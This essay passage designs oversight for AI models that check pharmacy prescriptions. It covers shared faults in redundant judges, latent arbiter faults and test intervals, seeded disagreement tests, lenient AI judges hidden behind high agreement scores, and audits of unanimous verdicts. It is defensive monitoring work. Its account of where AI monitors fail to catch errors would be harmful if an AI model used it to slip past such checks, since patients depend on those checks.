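Replicating the arbiter, like triplicating a voter, helps against random faults but not against faults the copies share. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because the same software produced a number too large for either to handle. AI arbiters may have the same weakness. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of a pediatric system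 in which panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

The fourth possibility is to audit the arbiter's decisions afterwards. Because the auditor never changes the output, a bad audit does harm only if the arbiter is also failing. The auditor therefore needs less assurance than the arbiter, and auditing is the best answer to the regress. The drawback is that the audit may find the error after the patient has taken the drug.

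The auditor must also be separate from the arbiter. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives software engineers the rule that a task that performs an action should not also monitor it for faults, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the monitoring wrong too.

### When more safeguards make a system less safe

Adding another overseer can do harm as well as cost money. After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. An added guard might be working for the attackers, which Sagan treats as a common-cause failure. Guards might also work less hard because they rely on one another, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

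Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, replied in the same journal. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another but points out that Sagan's results depend on assumed numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard alone stops an attack 75% of the time, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. If any one guard can stop the attack, and their chances of doing so are independent, the whole force succeeds this often:

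| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first column, the third guard already makes the plant less safe. In the last column, nearly all the benefit comes from the first three guards, but the additional guards do no harm. No public data showed which column was closest to the truth. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation also depends on its assumptions.

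Bunn also notes that extra guards can make each guard more useful, for example by allowing a rule that nobody handles critical tasks alone. Bunn recommends settling the question for a particular plant with mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force.

All three mechanisms could affect a pharmacy. One bug in monitoring software that can shut down a faulty model could shut down all three models. A pharmacist may read a case less carefully because an AI auditor will review it later. The owner may decide that the auditor lets one pharmacist do the work of two. Bunn's answer also applies here. The pharmacy can measure how many errors get through with and without the new safeguard, and remove it if it doesn't help.

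### Faults that wait for a disagreement

A broken arbiter can go unnoticed for a long time because its judgment matters only when the channels disagree. If a fault makes the pharmacy's arbiter always follow model A, it still gives the correct verdict whenever all three models are right, and in many cases when they disagree. If the models are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the pharmacy's accuracy falls from the 97.2% of a working majority voter to 90%. At 400 prescriptions a day, that is about 29 extra errors a day, all of which look like ordinary mistakes.

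Regular tests limit how long such a fault can last. Let faults occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, and suppose that a test every $T$ days reveals any fault and the pharmacy repairs it immediately. At time $t$ after a test, the chance that the arbiter is already broken is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, or approximately $\lambda t$ when this is small. The average over the whole interval is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

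This is the *average unavailability*, the share of time the component is broken without anyone knowing. The factor of one half appears because a fault occurs, on average, midway between two tests.

If the arbiter develops one fault a year, perhaps because its developer updates the model, the results are:

| Time between tests | Share of time broken | Extra errors per fault |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.2% | about 440 |
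| One week | 1.0% | about 100 |
| One day | 0.14% | about 14 |

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose a daily test finds nine faults in ten, and the rest stay hidden until a yearly review. If hidden faults arise 0.1 times a year, they alone leave the arbiter broken about 5% of the time. The faults the daily test finds add only 0.12%. Testing every hour would therefore barely reduce the total, but a wider range of test cases could reduce it a great deal.

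### Seeded disagreements

The pharmacy can test the arbiter with invented disagreements. Real ones make a poor test because the pharmacy rarely knows the right answer and cases where the minority is right are rare. The software gives the arbiter an invented prescription with three stored replies, two approving and one warning of a real danger, and checks the arbiter's ruling. Because the replies are stored, the models don't have to run. The software must keep the result away from the cabinet, and it must not label the case as a test. Bunn mentions a similar weakness in mock attacks, where the guards know that the attack isn't real.

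Half of these *seeded disagreements* should have a correct majority. Otherwise an arbiter that always sided with the dissenter would get a perfect score.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used this kind of test on programs that review scientific papers. They inserted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors into copies of 30 real papers, putting only a few in each copy so that it resembled a normal paper. They used an unaltered copy of each paper to measure how often a reviewer raised false alarms.

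The best of 12 reviewing systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and the best on machine-learning papers found 81%. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points, so a pharmacy should not assume that any capable model will work as an arbiter. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they tested with may not match those real authors make. The pharmacy can reduce this problem by building its test cases from mistakes its pharmacists have caught.

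A few seeded cases are enough to find a total failure but not a partial one. If a fault makes the arbiter wrong on one disagreement in ten, ten seeded cases have a 65% chance of including at least one error, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. An arbiter that works properly will also get some of them wrong, so the pharmacy has to compare the error rate with the arbiter's normal one.

### What an overall score hides

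A pharmacy might prefer to watch a single number, the share of all verdicts that turn out to be right. That number says little about the arbiter. Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 classify 470 comments from reviews of scientific papers. The main question was whether a comment checks a paper's claims and methods or judges how valuable the paper is. A majority vote combined the three models' labels, and Na and Kim compared the result with the most common label among five people:

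| Models' labels | Comments | Panel matched the people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 430 | 407 | 94.7% |
| Split | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Total | 470 | 430 | 91.5% |

The overall agreement of 91.5% comes almost entirely from comments with no split for the voting rule to resolve. If a coin toss had replaced the vote and matched the people on half of the split comments, overall agreement would have fallen only to 90.9%. An arbiter that was wrong on every split comment would still have reached 86.6%.

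The 57.5% reflects more than bad voting, because the people also disagreed with one another on 118 of the comments. But it is the only figure in the table that shows how the arbiter performs when it has something to decide.

The table also shows that inspecting only the splits would miss 23 of the panel's 40 mismatches with the people, because all three models agreed on those comments. Na and Kim warn against using unanimity as a reason to skip inspection.

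A high overall score can also hide an arbiter's bias toward one kind of error. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested AI agents in simulated workdays. A language model judged whether each agent had met a list of requirements, such as getting a manager's approval before making an offer to a customer. People who hadn't seen the judge's rulings agreed with it on about 93% of the requirements. But the judge passed 29.5% of the requirements that a person thought the agent had failed, and failed only 3.3% of those that a person thought it had met.

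Some of those lenient rulings may have been correct, since two people working separately also disagreed on about one requirement in ten. After seeing the judge's rulings and discussing their own, pairs of reviewers reached full agreement on 150 workdays, and the judge's overall verdict matched theirs on 94.7% of them. On the other eight, the judge passed a workday that the reviewers failed. Without discussion, a reviewer and the judge agreed on only 82.0% of workdays. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may come from the reviewers moving towards the judge.

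The judge gave the same verdict three times in a row on 98.1% of workdays. This suggests that its verdicts have little random variation, but not that they are accurate, since a judge that passed everything would be perfectly consistent.

### Auditing the agreements

Abou Mrad and colleagues address these concerns for medical AI systems that send a case to a clinician when a judge and another reviewer disagree. They propose that the clinician also review a random sample of the cases on which the two agreed, because both may have made the same error and an AI judge can't refer a failure it doesn't detect.

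In one illustration, five of 100 invented medical notes lack an essential emergency instruction. A judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five others agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. Judges seem to be weak at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs could hardly distinguish a complete note from one with a fact removed. An arbiter might likewise overlook a missing warfarin entry.

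The auditor should assess each case before seeing the judge's verdict. In a study of mammograms that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

A pharmacy can check a modest random sample of unanimous verdicts to see whether its models share errors. If their errors are independent and each model is right 90% of the time, about one unanimous verdict in 700 is wrong. In the earlier example with easy and hard prescriptions, one in 16 is wrong. A sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would probably contain no errors if the models' errors were independent, but about six in the earlier example.

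Audits also have to continue, because the arbiter can change. In one of the cited studies, a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of cases to detect such changes, and reviewing fresh cases because a fixed set becomes outdated. They describe their requirements as proposals that still need testing.

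### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, deals with oversight and redundancy in separate articles. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice malfunctions, avoid trusting its output automatically, override that output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

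Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to withstand errors and faults. Designers may use technical redundancy to achieve this, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. Neither article mentions the component that combines redundant parts. An arbiter inside a high-risk system is part of that system, so the general duties cover it, but the law doesn't specify how to show that the arbiter works.

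These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. It also says the deadlines were delayed partly to have technical standards ready first. Software that checks prescriptions would probably count as a medical device and get the later date.

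On August 18, 2026, the US FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA asks in it how companies should evaluate an AI agent that supervises other AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper as a request for feedback and not as guidance.

### Oversight for the pharmacy

The pharmacy can avoid giving a language model the final decision. Three models read the original record and reply before they see one another's answers. Each can approve the prescription, reject it, or reject it because of a risk of serious harm. A fourth language model acts as a checker, and its only power is to refer a case to a pharmacist. It also searches the sales and hospital records, which the other three models don't see.

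The arbiter is a short piece of ordinary code. It releases the drug only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least two models approve.
- No model reports a risk of serious harm.
- The checker has replied and has no objection.

Everything else goes to the pharmacist. If a missing reply counts as an input, each of the three models has four possible states and the checker has three. That makes $4^3 \times 3 = 192$ combinations, so an engineer can test them all. The code can run on two machines as a self-checking pair, so a single broken machine causes a delay instead of a wrong release. For insulin and other drugs that can't wait, the pharmacist on duty has a key and a deadline for each case.

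If the checker starts objecting to everything, the pharmacist's queue fills up and someone notices within an hour, but nobody notices if it stops objecting, so the seeded tests have to find that fault. Every day, the software gives the checker ten invented cases that deserve a referral and ten that don't. Some of these cases involve a drug that appears in the sales records but is missing from the patient's list.

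If a healthy checker refers 90% of the cases that deserve it, a fault that stops all referrals is obvious on the first day. A partial fault takes longer to detect, but a drop from 90% to 70% would cut the weekly count from about 63 out of 70 to 49, which is far outside normal variation. The pharmacy also runs the full set of tests before it accepts a new version of any model or instruction.

The number of audits depends on the pharmacist's time. If 60 cases a day need a decision and each takes five minutes, the pharmacist has three hours left in an eight-hour shift, enough for 36 audits. The software could draw 24 of these from unanimous approvals and 12 from split votes in which the code would release the drug. It would mix them into the normal queue, and the pharmacist would record a verdict before seeing any model's answer. When the prescription isn't urgent, the audit would happen before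 the patient gets the drug, so it could still prevent harm. A second pharmacist would repeat a few audits each week, since pharmacists also make mistakes.

In the original warfarin case, models A and B approve the antibiotic and model C reports a risk of serious bleeding. The code sends the case to the pharmacist whatever the checker does, so one correct warning is enough to get it there. A faulty model could report serious harm every time, but this would quickly be visible in the queue.

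If a clerk has left warfarin off the list, all three models approve, and only the checker or an audit that happens to catch the error can stop the drug. With one fault a year and daily tests, the checker is broken without anyone knowing about 0.14% of the time. Even when it is working, it misses one such case in ten. The pharmacy would therefore gain much more from giving the checker better records to search than from testing it more often.
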